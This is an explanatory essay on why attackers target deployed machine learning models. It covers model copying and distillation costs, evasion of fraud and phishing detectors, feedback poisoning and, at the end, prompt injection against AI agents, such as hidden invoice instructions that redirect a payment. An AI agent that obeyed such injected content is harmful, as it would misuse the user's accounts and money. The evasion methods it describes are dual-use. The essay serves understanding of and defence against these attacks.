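# Why attackers target deployed machine learning models: proprietary value, continuous decisions and probing through normal queries

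## What a deployed model is, and the three reasons given for attacking it

A deployed machine learning model is a trained model that receives real inputs and returns outputs that people or programs act on. Banks use such models to screen card payments, and hospitals use them to sort medical scans. Some attackers try to copy a model, others to steer its answers, and others to extract details of the data used to build it. Researchers call the study of these attacks adversarial machine learning. The field goes back to the early 2000s and has grown very large. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in the US standards agency NIST's taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning*, counted more than 11,000 papers on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

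A common explanation gives three reasons why attackers target models. Models contain things of commercial value. They continuously make decisions that somebody may want to influence. Unlike with source code, attackers can probe them through ordinary use, without breaking in. How far each reason holds depends on how a model works and what its users can see.

### From past payments to a score

A bank that wants to catch fraudulent card payments as they happen might train a model on its records of millions of past payments. It knows whether most of them turned out to be fraud. The bank's engineers give these labelled payments to a training algorithm, which adjusts a set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model's outputs differ as little as possible from the labels. The bank stores the weights in a file, along with ordinary code for combining them with an input.

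A toy version fits on one line. Let *a* be the amount of a payment in hundreds of euros, let *m* be 1 if the merchant is abroad and 0 if not, and let *h* be the number of other payments on the card in the past hour. With invented parameters, the model computes

z = 0.5a + 1.5m + 0.8h − 4

and turns z into a probability of fraud with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The parameters are 0.5, 1.5, 0.8 and −4. A payment of €600 abroad, on a card with one other payment in the past hour, gives z = 1.3 and a probability of about 0.79. This is a confidence score, the probability that a model attaches to an output. Suppose the bank multiplies it by 100 and blocks every payment that scores 75 or more. The €600 payment fails, while a €500 payment with the same details scores 69 and goes through. The answer flips at about €560. All the inputs at which it flips, taken together, form the model's decision boundary.

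Real fraud models have many more inputs. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into raw features, such as the amount, the card brand and the merchant's country, and aggregated features, which summarise the history of the card or of the payment terminal. In the toy model, *h* is an aggregated feature, and a thief holding a stolen card number does not know its value.

The payments company Stripe runs a commercial counterpart called Radar. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, its models use hundreds of factors to give a payment a score from 0 to 99. By default, a score of 65 or above means elevated risk and 75 or above means high risk. Stripe blocks high-risk payments unless the merchant has arranged otherwise. Scoring often takes only milliseconds, according to Stripe's *Fraud scores explained*. Merchants can refund a payment and report it as fraudulent,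 and Stripe uses those reports to improve the models, so a model in service may keep changing.

A query is one input sent to a model together with the output it returns. People send queries mainly through applications and APIs. An application shows a person a finished result, such as a completed payment or a chatbot's reply. An API is the interface through which programs send queries, and it often returns more than a person would see. For example, Stripe's API returns a risk level for each payment to the merchant's software and, on certain plans, the risk score itself. The customer sees neither, and Stripe instructs merchants to present a decline for suspected fraud exactly as they would present a generic decline.

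The model is also only one part of what the bank runs. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), written by academics and industry practitioners, separates the model from the system around it, which includes the code that prepares the inputs and whatever happens to the outputs. In card fraud detection, that system usually includes hand-written rules that run beside the model and investigators who review the most suspicious cases. Some inputs never reach a model. Many network intrusion detection systems, for instance, send traffic that matches a known attack down a separate path that uses no machine learning.

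### The claim and its premises

*AI Model Security*, an undated explainer from the American cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, says attackers target models for three reasons: the "proprietary algorithms and training data" that models hold are worth money, models are always running and outsiders can influence the decisions they make in real time, and, "unlike source code, their behavior can be probed through normal queries", with "no breach required". Palo Alto Networks sells a product that protects against such attacks, Prisma AIRS, and advertises it in the explainer. This commercial interest doesn't make the claim wrong, but the company offers no evidence about what attackers want. It cites figures only for how widely organisations use AI and how much they invest in it.

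The claim bundles together at least five premises, any of which could fail while the others stand:

- Models hold things worth money.
- Outsiders can influence the decisions that models make.
- Outsiders can probe a model's behaviour through normal queries.
- Outsiders cannot probe source code in that way.
- None of this takes a breach, meaning that nobody has to get past a technical barrier to reach systems or data they have no permission to reach.

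The wording is loose in places. It is unclear, for example, in what sense a model "holds" its training data. The toy fraud model consists of four numbers and a formula, and contains no customer's payment. Larger models can retain much more, but how much an outsider can recover has to be tested by experiment. Palo Alto Networks' list of valuables also omits the parameters, although RAND, an American research organisation, describes them as encoding a model's core capabilities. Under some conditions, attackers can recover them through queries alone. The comparison with source code is awkward too, because people run a model but read source code.

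A bigger difficulty with calling all three "reasons" is that only the first two, commercial value and the chance to influence a decision, are motives. Easy probing is an opportunity, which explains how an attack is possible but not why anyone would attempt it. A website that names garden birds from photographs answers anybody's queries, but hardly anyone would profit from attacking it. Attackers have a clear motive to target the bank's fraud model, since every fraud it misses is worth money, but their opportunities to probe it are rather poor.

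Opportunity does affect which target an attacker picks. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers act only if they expect the benefit to exceed the cost, and easy probing lowers the cost. On a charitable reading, the point about normal queries explains why somebody who already wants what a model has to offer would query it instead of breaking into the server. Continuous operation is partly a motive and partly an opportunity, because a model that makes decisions around the clock gives an attacker more to gain and more chances to try.

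### What an attacker wants, knows and can do

To describe an attack precisely, researchers first specify the attacker's goal, initial knowledge and capabilities (what the attacker can alter, send or observe).

Vassilev and colleagues group attackers' goals by the kind of damage involved. An attacker may want to make the system slow or unusable for others, make it give wrong answers that suit the attacker, or obtain restricted information about the training data or the model itself. They classify copying a model under "privacy", where older security taxonomies would use "confidentiality". One goal can also serve another, since RAND's *Model Extraction* points out that a copy made through queries lets attackers look for weaknesses safely before they attack the original.

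An attacker may know everything about a model or almost nothing. A "white-box" attacker knows its parameters, design and training data. Vassilev and colleagues list the capabilities an attacker may have, including control over the training data, its labels, the model's parameters, its source code and the inputs it receives once deployed. They also list query access, which is the ability to submit inputs and receive predictions. The argument that attackers can probe a deployed model through normal queries relies on this capability.

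Black-box access means being able to send queries and see the outputs without seeing the parameters, code or training data. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers from leading security conferences and found that "black-box" attackers varied widely in strength. In one paper the attacker knew nothing about the model and had no similar data, while in another the attacker already had models trained for the same task. It was often unclear whether the "box" was the model or the entire system, a distinction that matters a good deal to an attacker outside an organization such as a bank.

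These categories can be tested on a fraudster, whose goal is to get a fraudulent payment classified as genuine. Lunghi and colleagues note that the fraudster, unlike someone who doctors a photograph to fool an image classifier, doesn't need to hide the manipulation from people, because investigators see only the few payments that look most suspicious. They assume the fraudster understands the system's general design and some fixed facts about the card, but knows neither the weights nor the card's history. Their assumption is weaker than the usual one in security research, which is that any secret can leak. They reason that a skilled fraudster might talk an employee into revealing how the system works, but could hardly do so often enough to threaten the system as a whole, and that the weights change over time anyway. The fraudster's capabilities are also limited, since they can choose the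 amount of a payment but cannot change the card's fixed features.

Probing is much harder when the fraudster doesn't know a card's history. In the toy model, a €600 payment abroad scores 79 on a card with one other payment in the past hour, and 62 on a card with none. The bank declines the first and approves the second. A fraudster who tries both cards sees identical payments get opposite results and cannot tell which number in the formula caused the difference.

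An attacker can usually experiment on an image classifier before attacking it, but Lunghi and colleagues stress that in card fraud every query is itself an attempted fraud, made with one of a limited supply of cards that the bank may block.

### Open, closed and invisible systems

Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind because they use "system interfaces readily available for normal use". This is a more careful version of the argument from normal queries. It assumes that the person sending a query can see the answer, which is often not the case, so Apruzzese and colleagues divide systems by what their users can see and do.

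In an open system, the source code is public. Examples include OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program, and GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. In a closed system, such as Google Translate, users can send inputs and see outputs but cannot inspect how the system produces them. Some closed systems are free to use, and others charge a fee or limit the number of queries. In an invisible system, only privileged users, such as administrators, control the machine learning system and see its outputs. Those outputs can affect other people, who may not know whether the system reacted to them, when, or why.

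These labels describe a relationship between a system and a user, so a single fraud model can carry all of them. It is open to the engineers who built it, closed to a merchant who receives a score through the API, and invisible to the person paying, whether or not that person is honest.

Black-box access gives an attacker pairs of known inputs and their outputs. Against an invisible system, the attacker has worse information about both. A fraudster doesn't know the card's history, which is part of the input, and instead of the output sees only an event, such as a declined payment, that may have several causes. Stripe tells merchants to show the same generic message for four kinds of decline: suspected fraud, a card reported lost, a card reported stolen, and a match with the merchant's own block list. Only suspected fraud involves a judgement about how risky the payment looks, and the person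 at the checkout cannot tell it from the rest.

Facebook's spam defences show the same effect on a larger scale. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, describe four layers that check in turn for automated activity, illegitimate accounts, abnormal behaviour and forbidden content. A blocked spammer typically cannot tell which layer was responsible, and identical posts may get different responses.

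However, an attacker can sometimes pay to see a model's output. According to the same paper, a phisher could learn the verdict of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that collect passwords) by subscribing to the product, loading the fake page and waiting for it to appear on the blocklist, although this is slow.

It is not settled how much a fraudster can learn by probing. The attacker in *FRAUD-RLA* finds out after each payment only whether the system blocked it, which is limited but usable information. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, is more sceptical. It points out that even an approval is ambiguous, because investigators may examine the payment afterwards and block the card. The bank also keeps updating the model, so what the fraudster learned last month may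 no longer apply. These obstacles matter less the more cards a fraudster has. With unlimited cards, a fraudster could use each one only once while studying the model, and could finish before the model had changed much. Lunghi and colleagues left open how many cards it would take to pose a realistic threat.

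## Proprietary value: what is worth copying and what a copy costs

Palo Alto Networks attributes the commercial value of models to the "proprietary algorithms and training data" they hold, but a model does not contain its training algorithm. Someone who obtained the finished parameters could use the model but could not rerun its training. The algorithm often isn't proprietary either, since most neural networks learn through some version of gradient descent, a standard textbook method of adjusting parameters.

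Most of a model's training data is not stored in the model, although models do memorise some individual records. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) attacked an image classifier with millions of parameters that its developers had trained on a billion private images. The classifier had less than one parameter per image, so it could not have stored them all.

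### Six assets

"Proprietary value" covers at least six assets. Whether an asset is worth attacking depends on who wants it, whether its owner keeps it secret, and what it would cost to recreate.

| Asset | Who would want it | Secret? | Costly to recreate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Rivals; attackers looking for weaknesses | Yes, unless the owner publishes them | Yes, for large models |
| Architecture and training settings | Rivals training their own models | Sometimes | Costly to find, cheap to reuse |
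| Training data | Rivals; people looking for personal details | Often | Yes, if private or labelled by experts |
| Learned behaviour | Rivals; customers who want to stop paying | No, users see it | Yes, for the strongest models |
| Reasoning traces | Rivals training models to reason | Often | Yes, without an equally able model |
| Hidden instructions | Makers of similar products; attackers | Usually | Rarely |

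The architecture is the layout of a network, such as how many layers it has. Training settings include how large a step the algorithm takes at each adjustment. Jagielski and colleagues note that the search for a good combination often costs more than the final training run. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of research on model theft, gives an example from Amazon's and Microsoft's model-training services. Customers could supply the settings themselves or pay more for the service to search for good ones, which it kept secret. Researchers showed that customers could extract those settings.

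A model's learned behaviour is an unusual proprietary asset because the owner shows it to every customer. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, notes that American AI companies guard their parameters with cybersecurity and insider-threat programmes, yet a rival can train on the answers they sell without access to those parameters. The rival may also want help with other parts of training. CNAS describes developers using a stronger model to write practice tasks, clean datasets and grade another model's work. Grading simple arithmetic takes little ability, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether a large program still works after being translated into another programming language.

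Reasoning traces are the intermediate text a language model writes while working towards an answer. Many companies hide them because a developer can use them to train another model on the steps of a solution as well as its result. According to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an Interconnects essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, fear of copying is probably why Google stopped showing users Gemini's traces.

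Hidden instructions are text that a company places before a user's message to set how the model should behave, such as which topics a shop's chatbot may discuss. A competitor could usually write its own version in a few days, so the instructions are probably worth more to somebody who wants to get around them.

### Theft and reconnaissance

What counts as a good copy depends on how the copier plans to use it. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) distinguishes theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants a substitute for the original, perhaps to stop paying for queries or to sell a competing service. In reconnaissance, the attacker uses the copy to prepare another attack, such as finding inputs that fool the original or working out whose records its developers trained it on.

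A thief cares about accuracy, meaning how often the copy gives the right answer. An attacker on reconnaissance cares about fidelity, meaning how often the copy gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. Take an input x whose correct label is y, and write O(x) for the original's answer and C(x) for the copy's. Then

accuracy = the probability that C(x) = y

fidelity = the probability that C(x) = O(x)

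Suppose the bank's fraud model judges ten payments and gets eight right, blocking one genuine payment of €600 and approving one fraudulent payment of €500. A copy that gives the same ten answers has 100% fidelity and 80% accuracy, while a copy that gets all ten right has 80% fidelity and 100% accuracy. A company that sells fraud screening would prefer the more accurate copy, but a fraudster would prefer the one that repeats the bank's errors, because it approves the same €500 payment as the bank.

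Both measures depend on which inputs one counts. A copy might match the original on 99% of everyday payments and still differ on the strange ones a fraudster would construct. Jagielski and colleagues call a copy functionally equivalent if it gives the same output as the original on every possible input. Nobody can do better from inputs and outputs alone, since different parameters can produce identical behaviour. In a common kind of neural network, for instance, doubling the numbers going into an internal unit and halving the numbers coming out of it leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

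Training a copy on the original model's answers is a good way to make it accurate but a poor way to achieve perfect fidelity. Jagielski and Papernot describe an experiment in which the researchers ran the original developer's training process twice. The two runs produced different models because training starts from random numbers, takes the examples in random order, and runs on chips whose arithmetic varies slightly. An attacker who knew the architecture and had all the training data would face the same problem, though it hardly matters if the aim is theft.

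### When copying pays

Let V be what a copy is worth to the copier. The copier pays query fees Q, the cost T of training the copy, and an expected penalty P, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by what the punishment would cost. Let D be the cost of developing a comparable model independently. Theft pays when

Q + T + P < V and Q + T + P < D

If the total exceeds V, the copy isn't worth having. If it exceeds D, the copier would do better to build a model from scratch.

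D matters much less for reconnaissance. The fraudster wants to find the errors in the bank's model, and an independently trained fraud model, however good, would have its own errors instead. V is then whatever the later attack brings in, so a model that nobody would buy can still be worth copying.

P is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. AI companies' terms of service have long forbidden customers from using outputs to build competing models, but Interconnects observes that nobody has taken action against the smaller developers who did so. The penalty may rise. CNAS reports that in April 2026 a US House committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish foreign companies that extract American models' abilities. The bill imposes no penalty unless it becomes law.

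### What 16 million exchanges cost

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on its Claude models' answers, which they collected in more than 16 million exchanges through fraudulent accounts. Anthropic did not give the length of the answers or the fees. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies charge by the token. Assume 2,000 tokens per answer and a price of $15 per million:

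16,000,000 × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens

32,000 million tokens × $15 = $480,000

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the costs and progress of AI, estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, about 8,500 times the figure above. Costs have since risen steeply. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing power for the whole of 2026. Those totals include the cost of serving customers, so the 2025 figure is a better comparison.

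Figures for compute also leave out salaries. In an older study of leading models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Epoch AI attributed 29–49% of development costs to research staff, 47–67% to hardware, and the small remainder to energy.

Copying costs more than a ratio of 8,500 to 1 suggests, partly because the assumed answers are probably too short. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimates a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens. At $15 per million tokens, that would cost between $2.3 million and $6 million. Even $6 million is less than 0.2% of $4.1 billion, so copying would still be cheap by comparison.

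The bigger omission is T. A copier has to start with a capable model of its own and work out how to use the answers. Interconnects calls this a research problem and notes that training on a stronger model's outputs sometimes makes the weaker model worse. The best models also need large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for successes. Most of the computing cost of reinforcement learning comes from generating those attempts, and bought answers cannot replace them because the model in training has to make the attempts itself.

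MiniMax spent $141 million on compute for research and development in the year to September 2025, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Anthropic attributes 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. Those would have cost $390,000 with answers of 2,000 tokens, or $4.9 million with answers of 25,000. Even the higher sum is only about 3.5% of MiniMax's compute spending for that year, though the campaign may not have fallen entirely within it.

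The $4.1 billion also paid for a year's work on all of Anthropic's models and their full range of abilities, while the copiers concentrated on a few abilities, such as programming and using software tools. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that a developer can get close to a stronger model's broad abilities with several times less compute by training on its outputs. It describes the evidence as patchy and considers a tenfold saving unlikely, except for narrow skills. Anthropic's phrase "a fraction of the cost" is roughly consistent with this estimate, unless the fraction is taken to be 1/8,500.

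Setting D at $4.1 billion would also be wrong, because a company that follows the leaders can develop a comparable model for less than they spent. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about a tenth went on the final training runs of models it released. Much of the rest paid for experiments, and a follower who already knows which ideas work can skip some of those experiments without copying any answers. *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came fairly close to its performance within seven months, when only the outline of its design was public.

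It is unclear how much followers save in this way. If they could skip most experiments, final training runs should make up a larger share of their research compute than of a leader's. Denain and Wu estimate this share at just under 10% for OpenAI, compared with 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai, both Chinese companies. MiniMax's share fits the prediction, but Z.ai's is only slightly above OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

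Copying a model does not reduce the cost of running it. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* explains that a company pays for research once, however many customers it has, but pays for computing each time someone uses the model. A thief who wants to stop paying for queries still has to buy or rent chips to run the copy.

CNAS reasons that well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market would not run these campaigns unless they were worthwhile. This is a fair inference about MiniMax, with its 13 million exchanges. It is much weaker for DeepSeek, to which Anthropic attributes just over 150,000. By the same arithmetic, those cost $4,500, or about $56,000 if the answers were long. A company might well spend that on an experiment without knowing whether it would work.

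### Open, small and short-lived models

Some models have little or no proprietary value. If a developer has published the parameters, anyone can download them, so there is no need to steal them. An attacker who wants a copy to study before an attack can get an exact one for free. The developer may still keep the training data and methods private. If a company has trained an open model further on its own records, only its additions are secret.

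Strong open models also make it less worthwhile to copy closed ones. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that the best open models can now serve as teachers, so developers don't need to query Claude or GPT. CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has copied an American model's abilities, others can learn freely from that developer's model. But open models do not yet offer the newest abilities. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open model six or seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. Developers who can't wait that long still have a reason to query closed models.

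How easily an outsider could retrain a model depends more on the data than on the model's size, so even a small model can be worth copying. With the bank's labelled payments, a laptop could work out the toy fraud model's four parameters in a moment, but an outsider would struggle to get those payments, so D is high. D is low for the website that names garden birds because labelled photographs of birds are easy to find.

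Copying a model often saves a thief the expense of labelling data. Jagielski and Papernot point out that the thief supplies unlabelled inputs and the original model labels them. When Jagielski and colleagues attacked the classifier trained on a billion labelled images, they drew their queries from a public collection of only 1.3 million images.

The value of a copy can also fall quickly. Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. This is the price of using models, not of developing them, but it limits what the owner of a copy can charge. At that rate, if a copy took three months to train, the price of the work it can do would nearly halve before it was ready.

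When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its queries to that model within 24 hours.

A model's short commercial life doesn't always discourage copying. If a company would need two years to develop an ability itself, customers might no longer pay much for it by then, whereas a copy could reach the market in time. The company can also use what it gained from the copy in its next model. A copy made for reconnaissance, by contrast, remains useful only until the owner changes the original so much that the two no longer make the same errors.

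## Continuous decisions: what an attacker gains by influencing them

Palo Alto Networks' second reason is that models run continuously and make real-time decisions that outsiders can influence. A decision is automated when a system turns a model's output into an action without a person approving that case. The bank's fraud model only produces a score, and the automated decision comes from a rule that declines every payment scoring 75 or more.

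"Continuous" can mean that a system makes many decisions, that it acts immediately without human review, or that it keeps learning from new data. Many systems do only some of these things. A driver-assistance program brakes within a fraction of a second and nobody reviews the decision, but its parameters may stay the same for months. An employer may use a model to sort thousands of job applications, but run it only once a week and have a recruiter read the fifty it ranks highest.

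When a model processes many payments, a fraudulent one can go unnoticed among the genuine ones. Because the model decides quickly, the goods can leave the shop before anybody looks at the payment. If the model keeps learning from new data, outsiders can change its later decisions through the data they supply, but the owner can also use new data to correct an error that attackers have found.

### The fraudster's profit

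Let a fraudster make n attempts, each costing c and succeeding with probability p. A success brings in v, and working out how to get past the bank costs F once. Then

expected profit = n(pv − c) − F

In an invented example, a stolen card costs €20, goods bought for €500 resell for €250, and one payment in ten gets through. The average attempt brings in €25 and costs €20, so the fraudster earns €5 per card. If the preparation cost €2,000, the fraudster loses €1,500 with 100 cards and makes €3,000 with 1,000.

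The fraudster's profit depends heavily on the success rate. If the fraudster finds an error in the model that raises the rate from 10% to 20%, the profit per card goes from €5 to €30, and 1,000 cards make €28,000. If the bank improves the model and the rate falls to 7%, the fraudster loses €2.50 on every card. The break-even rate is c/v, here 8%, so a bank can make this kind of fraud unprofitable without stopping all of it.

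The number of attempts the fraudster can make, n, depends little on how many payments the bank handles. A bank that processes ten million payments a day doesn't give the fraudster more stolen cards than one that processes ten thousand. The fraudster cares more about how long an error stays usable. The error above is worth an extra €25 per card, or €2,500 if the bank corrects it after 100 cards and €25,000 if it corrects it after 1,000. Banks often discover that they approved a fraudulent payment only when the cardholder complains, which may be weeks later.

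### Evasion

Evasion means choosing or altering an input so that a trained model gives the answer the attacker wants. For example, a fraudster evades the toy model by spending €500 instead of €600 to stay under its limit. This is possible because a decision boundary only approximates the real difference between fraudulent and genuine payments, so the model classifies some fraud as genuine.

An attacker who knows the parameters can calculate which changes will help. In the toy model, every €100 off the amount lowers z by 0.5. For a neural network, the same calculation produces a gradient, a list of how strongly the output responds to each part of the input. Small changes can add up when an input has many parts. In a hypothetical image model where 1,000 pixels each have a weight of 0.5 or −0.5, changing every pixel by 0.01, in whichever direction lowers z, would lower it by 5. A score of 79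 would fall to 2, and a person might not see any difference in the picture. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example.

An attacker who sees only whether an input passes can still find the boundary by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. Say the fraudster knows that the bank approves €500 and declines €600. If a payment of €550 goes through, the boundary lies between €550 and €600. If a payment of €575 then fails, the boundary lies between €550 and €575. Seven queries narrow the original €100 range to less than €1. With many features, an attacker can run this search along a line between an input the model accepts and one it rejects, then look for other points on the boundary that require less change to the rejected input.

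The search depends on nothing else changing between queries. A fraudster who doesn't know the cards' histories can't ensure this, because the boundary in the toy example rises from about €560 to about €720 on a card with no other recent payment.

Attackers can send fewer queries to a target model by developing their attack on a substitute, a model of their own that does the same job. They know the substitute's parameters, so they can calculate gradients, build an input that fools it, and send only the finished input to the target. These inputs often fool the target too, because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar patterns. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues demonstrated this in 2017 against a model hosted by the company MetaMind, without knowing its parameters or training data. They trained a substitute on the model's answers to their queries and used it to create altered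 images, 84% of which the MetaMind model misclassified.

Evasion differs from exploiting a software bug. A bug makes a program do something its programmers didn't intend, such as accept a negative amount, and the exploit stops working once they correct the faulty line. During evasion, the bank's code runs as intended. The error is in the model's learned parameters, though no single parameter need be wrong, and retraining may remove that error but introduce others.

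A fraud model with fixed parameters gives the same input the same score every time, so an attacker can reuse an error until the bank changes its system. A human clerk who has approved one odd payment may hesitate at the tenth or ask a colleague. A good cover story might persuade the clerk, but it has no effect on a model whose only inputs are the amount, the merchant and the card's history.

### Poisoning through feedback

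Poisoning changes a model's later behaviour by influencing the data it learns from, whereas evasion leaves the model unchanged. Attackers can attempt poisoning whenever the owner trains a deployed model on what users do or report.

A spam filter might score a phrase by the share of messages containing it that users have marked as spam. If users have marked 900 of these messages as spam and 100 as legitimate, the score is 90%. A spammer with enough accounts to mark another 1,100 as legitimate can lower the score to 43% (900 out of 2,100), and the filter may start letting the phrase through for everybody. The provider can give less weight to reports from new or suspicious accounts, so that the spammer has to pay for more credible ones.

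In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, said spammers had made at least four large-scale attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. They had reported huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. Spammers evidently thought this was worth the effort, but that doesn't mean it worked.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a more famous but less clear example. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016, and within a day it was posting racist abuse. The company withdrew it and blamed a coordinated attack. Users produced some of the worst messages by telling Tay to repeat their words, which involves no learning. Microsoft published little about how much of the rest resulted from learning.

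Poisoning is usually a less direct way to make money than evasion. Attackers have to wait until the owner retrains the model, and a weakened spam filter also lets through their competitors' spam.

### Simple tactics and optimisation

Most research on evasion uses optimisation, in which the attacker works out changes to the input from gradients or long series of queries. Apruzzese and colleagues draw on three case studies to argue that real attackers mostly use methods that take less effort.

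One insider's account describes the four layers of Facebook's spam defences, though it is not an experiment and gives no success rates. Its main lesson is that the kind of model researchers usually attack is only a small part of what a spammer has to get past. Those models, which detect things like nudity or hate speech, mostly work in the last layer, so an earlier layer may block an image that would have fooled them. The first layer stops people from sending many test posts in a short time, as a boundary search would require. The layers also share information, so Facebook may lower the limit on how fast an account can act if the account looks suspicious but not suspicious enough to block. When a layer flags a post, Facebook may delete it, ban the user, ask for proof that the user is human, or wait.

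In another case study, the researchers looked for adversarial examples in the records of a commercial phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of web pages. Among those imitating the 40 most targeted websites, it was uncertain about 9,174, which went to human analysts. Two of the researchers reviewed these pages until they had found 100 that somebody might have altered to evade the detector, and they had to review 4,600 to do so. The alterations were crude. Phishers had restyled the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left out the company's name on 16. Some pages combined several of these tricks, most of which make it harder for software to read text in an image.

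This sample would miss any phisher who had used optimisation and succeeded completely, because the detector would have confidently passed the page and no analyst would have seen it. Apruzzese and colleagues also admit that they cannot prove how any particular phisher made a page. The study is good evidence that simple tactics are common and can cause problems for a commercial detector, but weak evidence that optimised pages are rare.

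Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) found similar evidence in a larger collection. For *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, they gathered 451,000 real phishing pages, tested seven research detectors and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some pages evaded the detectors because the logo was missing or in a different colour. Others had no login form, which one step of the detection process relied on. The phishers probably did not have these seven detectors in mind, though, so some of the evasions may have been accidental.

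A phisher who gets past the detector gains nothing unless the page then fools a person. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, showed web pages to 470 people and asked them which were fake. The participants recognised evasive pages from the July 2022 collection more easily than ordinary phishing pages. The researchers also tested four kinds of evasive page that they made themselves. Three fooled people about as well as ordinary phishing, but the pages with added spelling mistakes were easier to spot. Participants knew they were looking for phishing, so they were probably more alert than usual.

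In the profit formula, a phisher's p is therefore the chance of passing the detector multiplied by the chance of fooling the visitor. Suppose blurring a logo raises the chance of passing the detector from 10% to 30% but lowers the chance of fooling the visitor from 20% to 5%. The overall success rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, so the phisher does better with the original logo.

The third case study is a contest held in August and September 2021. Entrants received ten phishing pages and had to alter each one so that seven detectors all gave it a phishing probability below 0.1, without changing how it looked in a browser. They could send unlimited queries and saw the exact probability each time, access that real phishers rarely have. Four teams managed all 70 evasions, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries, and the organisers ranked them in that order.

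Apruzzese and colleagues object that the number of queries is a poor measure of effort. The third-place entrant worked alone and finished on day 12, while the winners, a team of two, finished on day 42. The winners had planned to copy the detectors but decided this would take too many queries, so they relied on their knowledge of how web pages work. The 42 days probably overstate their labour, since they deliberately waited to see how others were doing. The fourth-place team seems to have automated its queries, which took very little effort. If every query had used up a €20 stolen card, that team would have spent nearly €200,000 and the winners €6,400.

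The organisers retrained the detectors for the 2022 contest. Gao, Ampel and Samtani, who came third, report in *Evading Anti-Phishing Models* (2024) that the approach of the previous year's best teams scored only 20 points out of 80. A modified approach scored 46. It brought 67 of the 80 probabilities below the threshold, but some of the altered pages no longer looked like the originals and so didn't count. Retraining had made the old approach much less effective, and the attackers had to incur F again, but a modest change recovered much of what they had lost.

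More recent work shows that optimisation can also be the easy option. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on the system that checks Gmail attachments for malware. After a quick scan for known threats, Gmail used a neural network called Magika to identify each file's type and send it to a specialised scanner. Google had published Magika with the same parameters that Gmail used, so the researchers could calculate gradients directly, without a substitute. Changing 13 bytes of a file made Magika misidentify it in 90% of cases, so a malicious PDF could be sent to a scanner meant for Windows programs. With Gmail's permission, the researchers confirmed that such files could get through the whole system. Google has since deployed a more robust version, against which a well-resourced attacker has to change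 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

Researchers, several of them at Google, carried out this attack, so it is not evidence of what criminals do. But it does suggest when criminals might turn to optimisation. The model's parameters were public, and that model alone decided where the file went. The altered file also did not have to look convincing, since malicious software works just as well with 13 odd bytes that nobody will read. A phishing page has to persuade a visitor, so crude but familiar visual tricks are a more natural choice there.

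### Agents that send email and spend money

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools, such as an email account, a payment card or a command line. An attacker who influences an agent may be able to make it do anything it has permission to do, whereas influencing one decision of a fraud model gets one payment approved.

The usual method is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content the agent will read. A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and can't reliably tell them apart. If a user asks an agent to pay the month's invoices, and one invoice contains hidden instructions to send the money elsewhere, the agent may treat those instructions as part of its task. The attacker doesn't need to query the agent or see its output.

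In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) measured how often people attempt this on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Anyone with an account can report a fault in a public project, and many projects now use agents to sort the reports, review proposed changes and run commands. These agents often hold passwords or other credentials. Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million reports, proposed changes and comments from August 2025 to September 2026 for text that GitHub hides from human readers but that agents receive. About 4.9 million items contained some. They narrowed these to 5,251 by using language models and comparing the text with the projects' own templates, and reviewers then checked each one. The models had labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 as attacks, but the reviewers confirmed only 32 of those.

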